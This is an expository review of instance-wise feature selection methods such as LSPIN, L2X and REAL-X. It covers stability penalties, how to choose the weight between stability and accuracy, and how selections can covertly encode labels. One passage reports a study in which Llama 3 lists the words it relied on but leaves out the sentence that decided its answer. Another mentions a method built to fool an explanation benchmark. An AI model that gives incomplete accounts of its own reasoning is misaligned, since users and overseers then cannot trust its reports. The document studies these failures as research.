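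The weight they chose, 1, is also hard to interpret. They trained on all 800 training cells at once, so each cell had about 400 partners of the other type. Suppose the model opens a decoy gene for all microglia and none of the other cells. If the kernel is close to 0 between types, the reversed term as printed would lower the average loss by up to 400, while the sparsity penalty, with a weight of at most 50, would raise it by no more than 25. Training would then tend to open every decoy for one of the types. Since this did not happen, the code probably averages over partners, or the kernel gave even unlike cells values close to 1. Anyone repeating the experiment should check this first.

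### Genes that can replace each other

Leaving out genes correlated with the markers made the task easier than a real search. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) describes a breast cancer dataset in which two genes, H3F3A and EIF5B, are so strongly correlated that one may be selected in about half of the random subsamples and the other in the other half. Two models with no gene in common can also make very similar predictions. *StackFeat RL* (2026), which presents a method for finding repeatable sets of genes, notes that small changes in the data can produce entirely different selections when genes far outnumber samples.

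Both papers are about retraining stability, but a near-duplicate of ITGAM in the brain-cell data could also have made the masks differ from one microglia cell to another within a single trained model. A stability penalty would discourage those differences, but retraining could still switch the selection to the other gene.

### On small gene datasets, no penalty worked best

Jiang and colleagues later tried LSPIN on seven biomedical datasets with 62 to 200 samples and 2,000 to 5,966 features each. They tuned its settings on validation data, using 25 runs per dataset. On every dataset, LSPIN reached its highest accuracy with a stability weight of 0.

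This is stronger evidence about accuracy than the digit experiment, since it covers more datasets and many more runs. But Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the penalty reduced accuracy or how it changed the masks. A user willing to give up half a percentage point of accuracy for much steadier masks could not tell from these results whether the penalty would make that possible.

They suggest that the penalty did harm because distances between samples are misleading when there are thousands of features. A simple calculation supports this. Their smallest dataset has 62 samples with 2,000 genes, which they rescaled to have equal variance. If the genes were independent, a typical pair of samples would be about 63 apart, and nearly all pairs would be between 61 and 65 apart. A Gaussian kernel that gives the typical pair a weight of 0.50 would give a pair at distance 61 a weight of 0.52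 and a pair at distance 65 a weight of 0.48. The penalty would then pull all the masks together about equally, regardless of class. Real genes are correlated, which spreads the distances out, but the closest samples may still not need the same genes.

Jiang and colleagues also question the aim of making masks similar. They think samples of one class should resemble each other after masking, which depends on both which features are selected and their values. The selector that picks ITGAM for every cell produces identical masks, so only the values of ITGAM separate the two types.

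Their own model, ProtoGate, applies this idea. It classifies each sample by comparing it with the most similar training samples after masking. Training reduces how many of these neighbours have a different label, so samples of one class become more alike after masking, even if their masks differ.

ProtoGate also penalizes the first layer of its selector, which encourages the selector to use a common set of features and makes masks more alike across the whole dataset. Jiang and colleagues tried six weights for this penalty, from 0 to 0.001. For each sample, they counted the features that the model selected for at least one other sample but not for that one, then averaged the counts and divided by the total number of features. Raising the weight lowered this measure but did not reliably improve accuracy.

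They then compared the best weight for each dataset with the largest one. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on only one dataset, the breast cancer one. A test across all seven datasets gave a p-value of 0.0156, but this is weak evidence that the largest weight lowers accuracy. It is the smallest value the test can give with seven datasets, and it occurs whenever all the differences are in the same direction, which is expected if one of the two weights was chosen because it performed best.

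The sweep comes closer than the digit experiment to showing how selections change as a penalty grows, but it doesn't measure same-class stability. Its measure pools all the classes, and a feature selected for one sample counts as much as one selected for half the samples. In the earlier example of four cells and ten genes, the masks together cover six genes and each contains three, so the measure is 3/10. It would be the same if the four cells belonged to two types with different masks.

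### Rewarding differences between neighbours

One of LSPIN's creators later helped design a model with the opposite aim, which is to give neighbouring examples different explanations. The model, described in Svirsky and Lindenbaum's *Interpretable Deep Clustering for Tabular Data* (2023), groups examples without using labels and has the same noisy gates as LSPIN. Svirsky and Lindenbaum call the difference between neighbours' explanations uniqueness, and measure it with the same kind of ratio as the Lipschitz score, except that a higher value is better.

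To encourage uniqueness, they add the term

−½ log det(I + c ZᵀZ)

to the loss, where each row of Z contains the gates of one example, scaled to length 1, and c is a positive constant. For two examples and c = 1, the determinant is 3 if their gates are identical and 4 if they have no open gates in common. The term is then −0.55 or −0.69, so the loss is lower when the gates differ.

On 10,000 MNIST images, Svirsky and Lindenbaum's model had a uniqueness of 0.69, while the seven combinations of clustering model and explanation method they compared it with scored between 0.01 and 0.15. The 0.69 isn't comparable with LSPIN's scores, because they used each image's two nearest neighbours and the 15 most important pixels. It also doesn't show what the extra term contributed, because they tested the model without several of its other components but reported no run without the term. They advise removing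 the term if unique explanations would confuse the user.

Svirsky and Lindenbaum's model also learns a second set of gates, with one mask for each cluster. They use the gates of single examples to explain individual assignments, and the cluster masks to identify features that a whole group shares. A biologist looking for marker genes could use the cluster masks, which are the same for every member by construction, and still examine how individual cells differ. LSPIN has only one mask per example for both purposes, so a penalty that makes its masks describe the class better also removes some of the differences between individuals.

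## Choosing the weight between stability and accuracy

The stability weight controls how strongly LSPIN favors agreement within a class over differences between individuals. No single value suits every task, and Yang and colleagues reported results on the digits for only two, 0 and 0.1. Training at many weights, then choosing one by a rule set in advance, is more informative. A small example shows what such a sweep might find.

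### A class with two subtypes

Suppose feature a identifies 80% of the members of a class, feature b identifies the other 20%, and the model may select only one feature per example. If the model selects the feature that identifies each member, it classifies 98% of them correctly. Two members drawn at random, with replacement, have the same mask with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Otherwise their masks share no features, so the mean Jaccard similarity is 0.68.

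If the model instead selects feature a for everyone, the mean Jaccard similarity is 1. Accuracy stays at 98% for the majority but falls from 98% to 58% for the minority, so accuracy for the class falls to 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%.

Let the loss be the error rate plus the stability weight λ₂ times the average squared distance between two members' masks. The masks {a} and {b} differ in two features, so their squared distance is 2. With separate masks, 32% of pairs contain one of each, so the average squared distance is 0.64 and the loss is 0.02 + 0.64λ₂. The shared mask has a loss of 0.10 at any weight. Separate masks therefore have the lower loss until λ₂ reaches 0.08/0.64 = 0.125, where the two losses are equal, and the shared mask has the lower loss above that.

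Moving only part of the minority to feature a is never the best option, because either moving all of it or moving none of it gives a lower loss. As the weight rises, accuracy therefore drops from 98% to 90% in one step.

In practice the step may come earlier or later, because training changes masks gradually. If the masks start out separate, moving a single minority member to feature a lowers the training objective only when λ₂ is above 0.167. If the mask starts out shared, giving one minority member its own feature lowers the objective only when λ₂ is below 0.1. Between these values the outcome can depend on where training began, so two random seeds may give quite different models at the same weight. LSPIN's warm-up without the penalty would tend to favour separate masks, since it lets them form first.

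If the model may select two features, the conflict disappears. Every member can have the mask {a, b}, with 98% accuracy and a Jaccard similarity of 1. This assumes that the predictor can tell from the two values which feature to use, for example because each is high only in the members it identifies. If slightly longer explanations are acceptable, allowing a second feature is worth trying before giving up accuracy.

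### Why the sparsity weight has to change too

With a sparsity weight λ₁ for each selected feature, the three options compare as follows:

| Masks | Loss | Accuracy | Mean Jaccard | Features per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, whichever suits the example | 0.02 + λ₁ + 0.64λ₂ | 98% | 0.68 | 1 |
| a for everyone | 0.10 + λ₁ | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| a and b for everyone | 0.02 + 2λ₁ | 98% | 1 | 2 |

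If λ₁ is 0.05, raising λ₂ above 0.078 moves the model from the first row to the third. A plot of accuracy and agreement would show perfect stability with no loss of accuracy, but it would not show that the masks had doubled in size. If λ₁ is 0.1, the model moves from the first row to the second instead, and accuracy falls.

On the digits, the size changed in the other direction, falling from a median of 7 pixels to 6 when Yang and colleagues turned on the penalty. Any such change affects accuracy and most agreement scores, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the stability penalty.

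The solution is to fix a target number of features and retune λ₁ at every stability weight until the median mask size on validation data matches it. Raising λ₁ shrinks the masks. The median can hide a few examples with very large masks, so the 90th percentile is worth checking as well. L2X needs no retuning because its user sets the number of features directly.

### Running the sweep

A reasonable procedure is:

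1. Set aside test data that will play no part in the choice, and divide the rest into training and validation data.
2. Fix the target number of features, the kernel, the batch size and the training schedule.
3. Write down the rule for choosing the weight.
4. Train the model with a stability weight of 0 and with weights on a logarithmic grid, such as 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on up to 10. Use at least five random seeds for each.
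5. On the validation data, compute accuracy, within-class agreement and faithfulness, and plot all three against the weight.
6. Discard every dominated setting, meaning one that another setting equals or beats on all three measures and beats on at least one.
7. Apply the rule, then evaluate the chosen model once on the test data.

A logarithmic grid makes sense because the useful range can be very wide. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's digit experiments, a weight of 0.0002 already made SENN's explanations visibly steadier, and the largest weight they tried was 1, 5,000 times as high. The grid should extend until the masks within each class are practically identical, because a shorter sweep may miss the region where accuracy starts to fall.

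This grid has ten settings including 0. If finding the right λ₁ for each setting takes three attempts with one seed, and the other four seeds reuse the result, the sweep requires 70 training runs, which is manageable for networks as small as LSPIN's. Comparing the masks that different seeds give the same image also measures retraining stability without further training.

The whole sweep is worth repeating for one or two larger targets. In the example above, it would show a serious conflict at one feature per example but none at two.

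### Choosing by a rule

Suppose a sweep produces these averages over five seeds:

| Stability weight | Accuracy (%) | Within-class agreement | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 98.4 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 98.3 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 98.2 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 97.6 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 95.0 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

We can rule out a weight of 0 because 0.01 is at least as good on every measure, and a weight of 0.3 because 0.1 is better on all three. The table does not determine which of the four remaining weights is best.

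A common rule is to choose the most stable setting whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. If accuracy at the best setting has a standard deviation of 0.34 points across five seeds, the standard error is 0.34/√5 = 0.15 points. Any setting with at least 98.25% accuracy then qualifies, and the most stable of these has a weight of 0.03.

Bommert, Rahnenführer and Lang (2021), in *Employing an Adjusted Stability Measure for Multi-Criteria Model Fitting on Data Sets*, use fixed tolerances instead. Their rule keeps every setting within 2.5 percentage points of the best accuracy, finds the highest stability among those, keeps the settings within 0.1 of it, and takes the most accurate of those. The second tolerance avoids giving up accuracy for a trivial gain in stability. In the table, the rule first excludes the weight of 1 because its accuracy is too low. The highest remaining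 agreement is 0.66, so the rule also excludes the weights 0.01 and 0.03, whose agreement is more than 0.1 lower, and selects the weight of 0.1.

Both rules have weaknesses. The standard error shrinks with more seeds, so using 20 seeds would raise the threshold in the example to about 98.32% and change the chosen weight to 0.01, even if the averages stayed the same. A fixed tolerance avoids this but has to suit the task. Bommert and colleagues chose theirs in preliminary studies of their own method. For a model with a 1.6% error rate, a tolerance of 2.5 points would allow errors to rise to 4.1%, more than double. It seems best to decide how many extra mistakes are acceptable, and to use the standard error only to check that the experiment can detect a difference of that size.

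A third option is to combine the two aims into one number. Hamer and Dupont (2021), in *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure*, maximise

γA + (1 − γ)φ,

where A is accuracy, φ is stability and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the user cares about accuracy. Equal weights may look neutral, but they mean that one point of accuracy is worth 0.01 of agreement. In the table they would select the weight of 1, with 95% accuracy and about three times as many mistakes as the best setting.

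The sum also cannot reach every reasonable compromise. It selects the weight 1 when γ is below about 0.88, 0.1 when γ is between there and about 0.99, and 0.01 when γ is higher. No value of γ selects 0.03, because on a plot of stability against accuracy that setting lies just below the line between its two neighbours. Hamer and Dupont acknowledge this restriction.

All of these rules use overall accuracy, which can hide the loss of a small subtype. If a subtype makes up 0.3% of the data and its error rate rises from 2% to 42%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.12 points. This is less than the standard error in the example, so the first rule would allow it. It is therefore important to check accuracy for each class and each known subtype, and to see which examples the model starts to misclassify as the weight rises. A minimum for faithfulness is also useful, and setting it at 0.95 would rule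 out the weight 0.1.

The best validation accuracy in a sweep is partly luck, since it is the highest of several noisy numbers. Bommert and colleagues therefore use nested cross-validation. They divide the data into ten parts and hold out each part in turn. Each time, they choose the setting by a second tenfold cross-validation within the other nine parts, so the held-out part never influences the choice. This is worth doing on small gene datasets, where a single test set may contain only a dozen patients.

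### Penalties for unsteady explanations of similar inputs

There is little direct evidence on how same-class stability trades off against accuracy, so most of the evidence has to come indirectly, from studies of neighbour stability and retraining stability.

SENN's penalty targets neighbour stability. On the digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report 99.11% accuracy without the penalty, 98.7% at the largest weight, and values in between for the other weights. On the standard test set of 10,000 images, this would be 89 mistakes without the penalty and about 130 at the largest weight. That difference is larger than sampling error would explain, although the paper gives only one figure for each setting. The model they use to illustrate their explanations reached 99.03%, so a moderate penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points.

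They also varied the weight on a breast cancer dataset and on COMPAS, a dataset of reoffending risk scores that US courts use in bail decisions. Here they describe a natural trade-off between stability and accuracy, but accuracy often rose when they added the penalty. They attribute this to regularisation, meaning that the penalty keeps the model from fitting noise in the training data. If so, accuracy may first rise and then fall as the weight increases, so comparing two weights could show either a gain or a loss.

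On the digits, Plumb and colleagues found that accuracy was 99% with and without ExpO's stability penalty, even though the penalty greatly reduced the differences between neighbouring explanations. But rounding accuracy to a whole percentage could hide a loss as large as SENN's. Plumb and colleagues also write that SENN's constraints lower its accuracy to roughly 97%, well below the figures from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

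The results for ExpO's fidelity version are more informative, because they come from 20 runs on each of seven regression datasets. With the penalty, LIME's explanations changed 74% to 97% less between neighbouring points. Prediction error fell on six of the datasets and rose from 0.14 to 0.15 on the seventh, with a standard error of 0.05. Flatter predictions would also have made the explanations steadier, but they would normally have increased the error.

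On a dataset of hospital patients, the same penalty reduced the change in LIME's explanations by more than 80%, and accuracy at predicting deaths rose from 83.0% to 83.4%. The version that varies one feature at a time takes less computation, but it reduced the change by less and lowered accuracy to 82.0%, so how a penalty measures stability can matter as much as its weight.

These results are encouraging, but they don't carry over directly to agreement within a class. Neighbour stability requires a model to behave similarly on similar inputs, which is sensible for most tasks and may help the model generalise. Same-class stability can require the same features for examples that are quite different, and in the two-subtype example that meant withholding the only useful feature from the minority. The direct evidence is also less favourable. LSPIN lost a little accuracy on the digits, and Jiang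 and colleagues found that LSPIN did best on small gene datasets with no stability penalty.

### Stability when the training data change

Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) found a trade-off between accuracy and stability under retraining in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*. They trained decision trees, sets of if-then rules and linear models on ten datasets with between 208 and 581,012 examples. For each combination of dataset, model type and data preparation, they trained 50 models on overlapping parts of the data and measured the correlation between the sets of features the models used. Linear models ranked highest for stability and lowest for accuracy, while trees were among the most accurate and the least stable.

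This compares different kinds of model, so it doesn't show that making a given model more stable would make it less accurate. Part of the result may also be an artefact. Ridge regression, one of the linear methods they used, rarely sets a coefficient to exactly zero, so it uses nearly every feature each time and appears stable without having selected anything. They also found that more stable models overfitted less, that is, their performance dropped less between training and test data, but a simple model can overfit less than a complex one and still be less accurate.

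Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, looked for the same relationship between accuracy and stability in a larger set of methods. They compared 14 ways of ranking features by importance, from linear coefficients to Shapley values, over 100 random splits of each dataset into training and test data, and measured how far the top features agreed between splits. Within most datasets, the more accurate methods were neither more nor less stable. The relationship was significant in only two datasets, and in one of these it arose because the neural networks predicted poorly and gave unstable rankings.

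With so few methods per dataset, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. But Gan and colleagues also found several datasets on which methods with similar accuracy differed widely in stability. On one DNA dataset, a random forest ranking had an overlap of more than 0.9 between repeats, while every other method scored below 0.3. This suggests that one can often gain stability without losing accuracy, at least by changing the method. It also means that high accuracy is no reason to skip measuring stability.

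Bommert and colleagues tested whether a choice rule can use this room. They used logistic regression with a limit on the number of features, and chose the limit either by accuracy alone or by their rule. Because they tuned this limit, they did not hold the number of features constant. They measured stability across the ten cross-validation models, using the adjusted score that gives credit for near-duplicate features.

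In the simulations, five features determined the class, and each had up to 24 near-duplicates. The rule gave about the same accuracy as tuning for accuracy alone, and it selected far fewer irrelevant or redundant features when there were enough near-duplicates. It missed slightly more of the relevant features. On eight of 12 real datasets, it produced smaller models with equal or better accuracy, and on the other four it made no real difference. Five of the eight improvements required the adjusted score, because the unadjusted score counted switching between near-duplicates as instability.

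They also tried stability selection, which repeats the selection on many subsamples and keeps the features that appear often enough. It missed many relevant features in the simulations with near-duplicates. If each subsample yields one of 25 interchangeable features with equal probability, each feature appears in about 4% of the subsamples, and none reaches a reasonable threshold. Training LSPIN with several seeds and keeping only the genes that most runs select could miss relevant genes for the same reason.

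### Gene selection with two objectives

*Joint optimization of predictive performance and selection stability* (Hamer and Dupont, 2020) adapts a gene selection method so that its user can directly trade accuracy against retraining stability. The original method, recursive feature elimination, repeatedly trains a linear model and discards the genes with the smallest coefficients until the desired number remain, here 20. In the new version, the user first picks N genes with a simple criterion that is applied to each gene separately. The elimination may not discard these, so it only chooses the other 20 − N. Setting N to 0 gives the original method, and setting it to 20 selects all 20 genes with the simple criterion.

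They tested it on six gene datasets with between 31 and 168 patients, drawing 1,000 random resamples of each. Stability rose considerably, sometimes without any loss of accuracy. On every dataset, the new method gave better trade-offs between stability and accuracy than the original did when they varied only its regularisation. Every selection contained 20 genes, so differences in selection size cannot explain the improvement.

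The best criterion for choosing the fixed genes was usually their variance across patients, which is computed without the diagnosis. It worked because the set of highest-variance genes hardly changes from one resample to the next. Fixing these genes therefore improved stability even if they were not particularly relevant to the disease, and the remaining genes could provide most of the predictive accuracy.

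In their 2021 paper on this problem, Hamer and Dupont give the example of a method that selects the same 15 genes in every run and another five that are never the same twice. The usual stability score, from Nogueira and colleagues, is 15/20 = 0.75 if the total number of genes is very large. Hamer and Dupont propose a score that counts each shared gene by the smaller of its importances in the two models being compared, then corrects for chance. If the five changing genes account for half of each model's total importance, this score is 0.5. It would approach 0 if the 15 fixed genes had almost no influence on the predictions.

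The choice of stability score affected which model they would have selected. On a prostate cancer dataset with 102 patients, they maximised γA + (1 − γ)φ with γ around 0.5. The model selected with the usual score had an accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 93.4% for the one selected with the importance-weighted score, a difference of about five wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. The usual score overstated the available gains in stability, so maximising the sum sacrificed more accuracy for them.

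LSPIN's stability penalty has the same weakness, because it compares only the gates, not how the predictor uses the selected features. Suppose two images of a 3 each have eight selected pixels and share four of them. The plain overlap is 50%. If each shared pixel has an importance of 0.25 and each of the others 1.75, the weighted overlap is only 12.5%. In the linear version of LSPIN, a pixel's importance could be the size of its contribution to the predicted digit's score. If plain agreement keeps rising as the penalty weight increases but weighted agreement stays level, the extra agreement comes from pixels that hardly affect the predictions, and a smaller penalty weight is better.

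## How a stable selection can mislead

Even a careful sweep can produce a model that has steady masks and accurate predictions but selects features that don't distinguish the class. This can happen in at least five ways, and a quick test reveals most of them.

### One mask for every class

A selector that opens the same gates whatever the input has perfect same-class stability. INVASE came close to this when Yang and colleagues compared LSPIN with other methods on the digits:

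| Method | Accuracy (%) | Median pixels | Lipschitz score | Diversity | k-means accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 85.07 | 11 | 0.162 | 13.43 | 43.02 |
| TabNet | 96.79 | 6 | 0.265 | 89.17 | 43.22 |
| L2X | 89.11 | 8 | 0.268 | 94.79 | 89.56 |
| REAL-X | 96.95 | 10 | 0.415 | 80.55 | 87.94 |
| Random forest with SHAP | 96.81 | 8 | 0.418 | 41.15 | 40.15 |

INVASE had the best Lipschitz score of these rivals and the lowest accuracy. It scored well because its masks were similar across digits, not because they were small. It selected the most pixels, which left more room for disagreement. If the formula counts each pair of digits once, a diversity of 13.43 means that the typical masks of two digits have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87, which two masks of 11 pixels reach when they share about ten. Jethani and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own run of INVASE and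 suspect that the method optimises poorly when there are many features.

INVASE uses nearly the same pixels for every digit, so someone who looked only at the 3s would wrongly conclude that it recognises a 3 by those pixels. The quickest test is to compare within-class and between-class agreement, which requires only the masks. If the two are about equal, a useful second test is to replace every mask with the most common one and measure accuracy again. If accuracy barely changes, the model is a global selector, and its masks contain no information about individual classes.

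A selector can be right to pick the same pixels for different classes. Ellinson and colleagues trained several models to tell 3s from 8s, which differ mainly in the arcs on the left that close the 8. Only *Hide&Seek* and REAL-X consistently selected those places in both digits. The same pixels can help identify either digit, as with the gap that separates a 4 from a 9, so a good selector for this task would have low diversity. INVASE's low diversity is suspicious mainly because its accuracy was also low.

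### A model too simple for the data

A model that can represent only simple relationships may choose the same wrong features every time. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* that a model's built-in explanation reflects a real discovery only if the model fits the data well. For example, linear regression coefficients measure feature importance correctly only if the true relationship is at least roughly linear.

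Suppose an outcome is y = x₁² + 0.3x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution. Feature 1 accounts for 96% of the variation in y. But large positive and large negative values of x₁ raise y equally, so the best straight-line fit of y against x₁ is flat. A linear model limited to one feature will therefore select feature 2. With 10,000 training examples, it will do so in practically every training run and for every example, so all the stability scores will be perfect even though the model explains only about 4% of the variation.

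The quickest test is to train a flexible model on all the features and compare its accuracy. Yang and colleagues' artificial tasks show how well the test might work, because their correct features are known. The F1 score in the table measures how well the linear version of LSPIN found those features, and the last column gives a random forest's accuracy. E1 is the 11-feature task from earlier.

| Task | Linear LSPIN, F1 score | Linear LSPIN, accuracy (%) | Random forest, accuracy (%) |
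|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.33 | 80.5 | 88.5 |
| E2 | 0.72 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| E3 | 0.47 | 73.5 | 87.0 |
| E4 | 0.95 | 90.0 | 86.0 |

The linear version was well behind the random forest on the two tasks where it chose the worst features, and ahead on the one where it chose almost the right ones. On E2 the gap was only two points, although the selection was far from perfect. The accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests test sets of about 200 examples, so a gap that small could be chance. The comparison can expose a bad fit, but a good fit is no guarantee of a good selection. (The stability penalty was off in these experiments, so they show wrong selections but not necessarily stable ones.)

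Allen and colleagues also suggest fitting several families of model and checking whether they give the same interpretation. This helps only if the families don't all share the assumption that causes the error. In the example with x₁², lasso and ridge regression would both prefer feature 2 because both are linear in the features, so their agreement would not be evidence that feature 2 is the right choice.

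### Masks that give away the class

A selector that receives the whole image can encode the answer in the positions of the features it selects, because the masked input contains those positions as well as the features' values. The usual argument for built-in selection, given in *Instance-wise Feature Selection*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, does not account for this. It holds that there is no ambiguity about what the predictor used, because the predictor depends only on the masked input.

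Jethani and colleagues prove that ordinary training rewards a selector for encoding the label in its choice of features. Suppose the input determines the label with certainty, and there are at least as many features as classes. If a model trains its selector and predictor together and pays a penalty for each selected feature, its best solution uses at most one feature per example. For example, the selector can classify the digit, then select pixel 300 for a 3 and pixel 301 for a 4. The predictor only has to map each pixel's position to a digit. Where the label is uncertain, different masks can represent different probabilities. There are 306,936 ways to select two pixels out of 784, enough to represent those probabilities very precisely.

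LSPIN also trains its two networks together and penalises open gates, so the argument applies to it. But the argument shows only that the best solution is a code, and training may stop at a different solution.

To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on images from which they had removed each pixel with probability one half. Random masks contain no information about the digit, so this network can learn only from the pixel values. They then gave EVAL-X the pixels that each model selected. BASE-X is a control that shares REAL-X's optimisation method but trains its selector and predictor together.

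| Model | Its own accuracy (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |

L2X selected one pixel per image, and EVAL-X did no better than always answering 1, which is correct for 11.35% of the test set. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for 1s and 7s, and an empty mask can also be a code.

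The same happened with 300 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75% to 54%, and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%, which is about what guessing would give. Two radiologists then ranked the four models on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

EVAL-X is less reliable on the digits when a mask has only ten pixels, because nearly all its training masks had between 350 and 434. This may account for some of INVASE's drop, since a model that picks nearly the same pixels for every digit can encode little about the label in its selection. EVAL-X also favors REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks in the same way. Neither point accounts for L2X's result. If a pixel is either dark or bright, one fixed pixel allows only two different answers,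 which can be right for little more than a fifth of the digits.

#### Switches that disappear from the mask

A partial code can hide a feature that matters for every example. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain. If a patient's level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to their risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the image, then leave troponin out of the selection. The predictor can still infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, but a doctor who reads the masks would not learn that troponin played a part.

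Ellinson and colleagues measured how often this happens. In their artificial data, the sign of one feature decides which others matter, so a correct mask always includes that feature. INVASE included it for about 51% of examples and L2X for about 58%, while REAL-X and *Hide&Seek* included it practically always. INVASE and L2X replace unselected features with zero, and a normally distributed feature is almost never exactly zero, so the predictor can treat a zero as "negative". The selector then needs to show the feature only when it is positive. Their theory therefore allows a rate of about half, which is close to INVASE's 51%. *Hide&Seek* prevents this by using random replacement values that look like real ones.

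Language models can also leave out the switch. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) asked Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word it relied on. Each review applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to the film, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the two. For more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the right adjective but not the sentence that determined which one was right.

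#### A definition, and what it leaves out

Puli and colleagues define encoding by asking whether the act of selection adds information. A selection encodes the label if, for some set S of features that it picks and some values a,

p(y | x_S = a, the model selected S) ≠ p(y | x_S = a).

Suppose a model selects the marker gene ITGAM for every microglial cell and PDGFRA for every cell of the other type, and the dataset has equal numbers of both. If ITGAM is active in all microglia and in no other cells, its value alone determines the cell type. Knowing that the model selected it adds no information, so the selection doesn't encode the label. But suppose the measurement misses ITGAM in 10% of microglia and records zero. A cell with zero ITGAM then has a 9% chance of being microglial. If we also know that the model selected ITGAM, the chance is 100%, so the selection encodes the label for those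 cells.

Under this definition, a constant mask never encodes information, because selecting the same features for every input adds none. A test for encoding could therefore miss INVASE's fault on the digits, which is a different problem.

The definition also shows a weakness in EVAL-X. In one experiment, Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, with two coloured patches on the left and two patches on the right that each show a cat or a dog. The colour determines which of the two animals sets the label. The scores below are average log-probabilities of the correct label, and a coin flip scores −0.69. Their own measure, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus 20 times the information that the act of selection adds.

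| Selected patches | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that it points to | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Always the bottom right animal | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position gives away the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X ranks the selection that hides the colour above the fixed patch, which always shows the same animal, and STRIPE-X reverses this order. One could object that the fixed patch is a poor explanation, since the animal it shows is often unrelated to the label. STRIPE-X ranks honest selections above useful ones, and whether that is right depends on the purpose.

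When limited to a single patch, REAL-X made the selection that hides the colour on every image. One patch cannot show both the colour and the animal, so a very tight limit on the number of features can cause encoding even in a model designed to avoid it. This doesn't contradict the results of Ellinson and colleagues, who let REAL-X choose how many features to select.

EVAL-X can also be deliberately manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that selects words by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label. With ten words per film review, these selections reached an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, too high for the test to flag them.

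#### Why a stability penalty can reward a code

If all members of a class have the same mask and every class has a different one, the mask identifies the class with certainty. Masks that serve as a code for the class can therefore score perfectly on both same-class stability and diversity. Honest selections can too, as the marker genes do when the measurements are reliable, so these two scores are not enough to distinguish an honest selection from a code.

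A code also incurs smaller penalties. Suppose a selector that doesn't use a code picks six pixels per image, and two images of a 3 share three of them because people write 3s differently. The squared distance between their masks is 6. With a label-based kernel, a stability weight of 0.1 and ten 3s in a batch, each 3 incurs a stability penalty of 9 × 6 × 0.1 = 5.4. A model that gave all ten digits equal probability would have a prediction error of only 2.3, so training strongly favors aligning the masks. A code with one pixel per digit has no stability penalty, and its sparsity penalty counts five fewer features per image.

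LSPIN's kernel compares inputs rather than labels, which slightly discourages a code, because the code has to change between a 4 and a similar-looking 9 and the kernel penalises that change. But two one-pixel masks can differ by at most 2, while two six-pixel masks can differ by 12, so the maximum penalty is still smaller for a one-pixel code.

#### Training a classifier on the masks alone

The quickest test for label encoding is to train a simple classifier to predict the class from the masks' zeros and ones alone, without the pixel values. This requires masks for both the training and the test examples. The baseline for the classifier's accuracy is the share of the largest class, which is about 11% for the digits.

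This is only a screen, and it can err in both directions. With reliable measurements, the marker-gene masks would give 100% accuracy without any encoding. Puli and colleagues give an example where the screen misses encoding. Let a, b and c be fair coin flips, and let the label equal a if c is 1 and b if c is 0, with a 10% chance of error. A selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but always hides c. The masks reveal c, which on its own says nothing about the label, so a classifier trained on them is right half the time. But if a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, and knowing that the selector chose to show a raises this to 0.9.

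If the classifier does well, a second check keeps the masks but fills the selected positions with values from an image of another class. If the predictor still outputs the original digit, it is relying on the positions.

Comparing training runs can also help, because the meaning of a code is arbitrary. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify graphs (sets of linked points) and select a few points as the explanation. One task is to decide whether a graph has more red or more blue points. Every graph also contains one green and one violet point, which don't affect the answer. A network can select the green point for one class and the violet point for the other, with perfect accuracy. The reverse would work equally well, so a second training run may swap them. Each run would then have perfect same-class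 stability, but their masks would disagree completely.

They also found codes after ordinary training. On graphs made from the MNIST digits, a network called SMGNN selected background pixels and still reached 86.8% accuracy. For 99.5% of its explanations, deleting some of the unselected points changed the prediction, so those points must have mattered. Such deletions can cause errors in any network by producing unusual graphs, but GSAT, another network trained on the same data, selected the digit itself, and its prediction changed in only 2.4% of cases. This kind of training can therefore lead to encoding, but does not always do so.

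#### LSPIN's clustering result

Yang and colleagues ran k-means, which groups examples without using labels, on the digits. Its accuracy was about 55% on the original images and between 96.8% and 98.0% on images masked by LSPIN. They took this as evidence that the selected pixels are useful in their own right, because a simple method could use them without labels.

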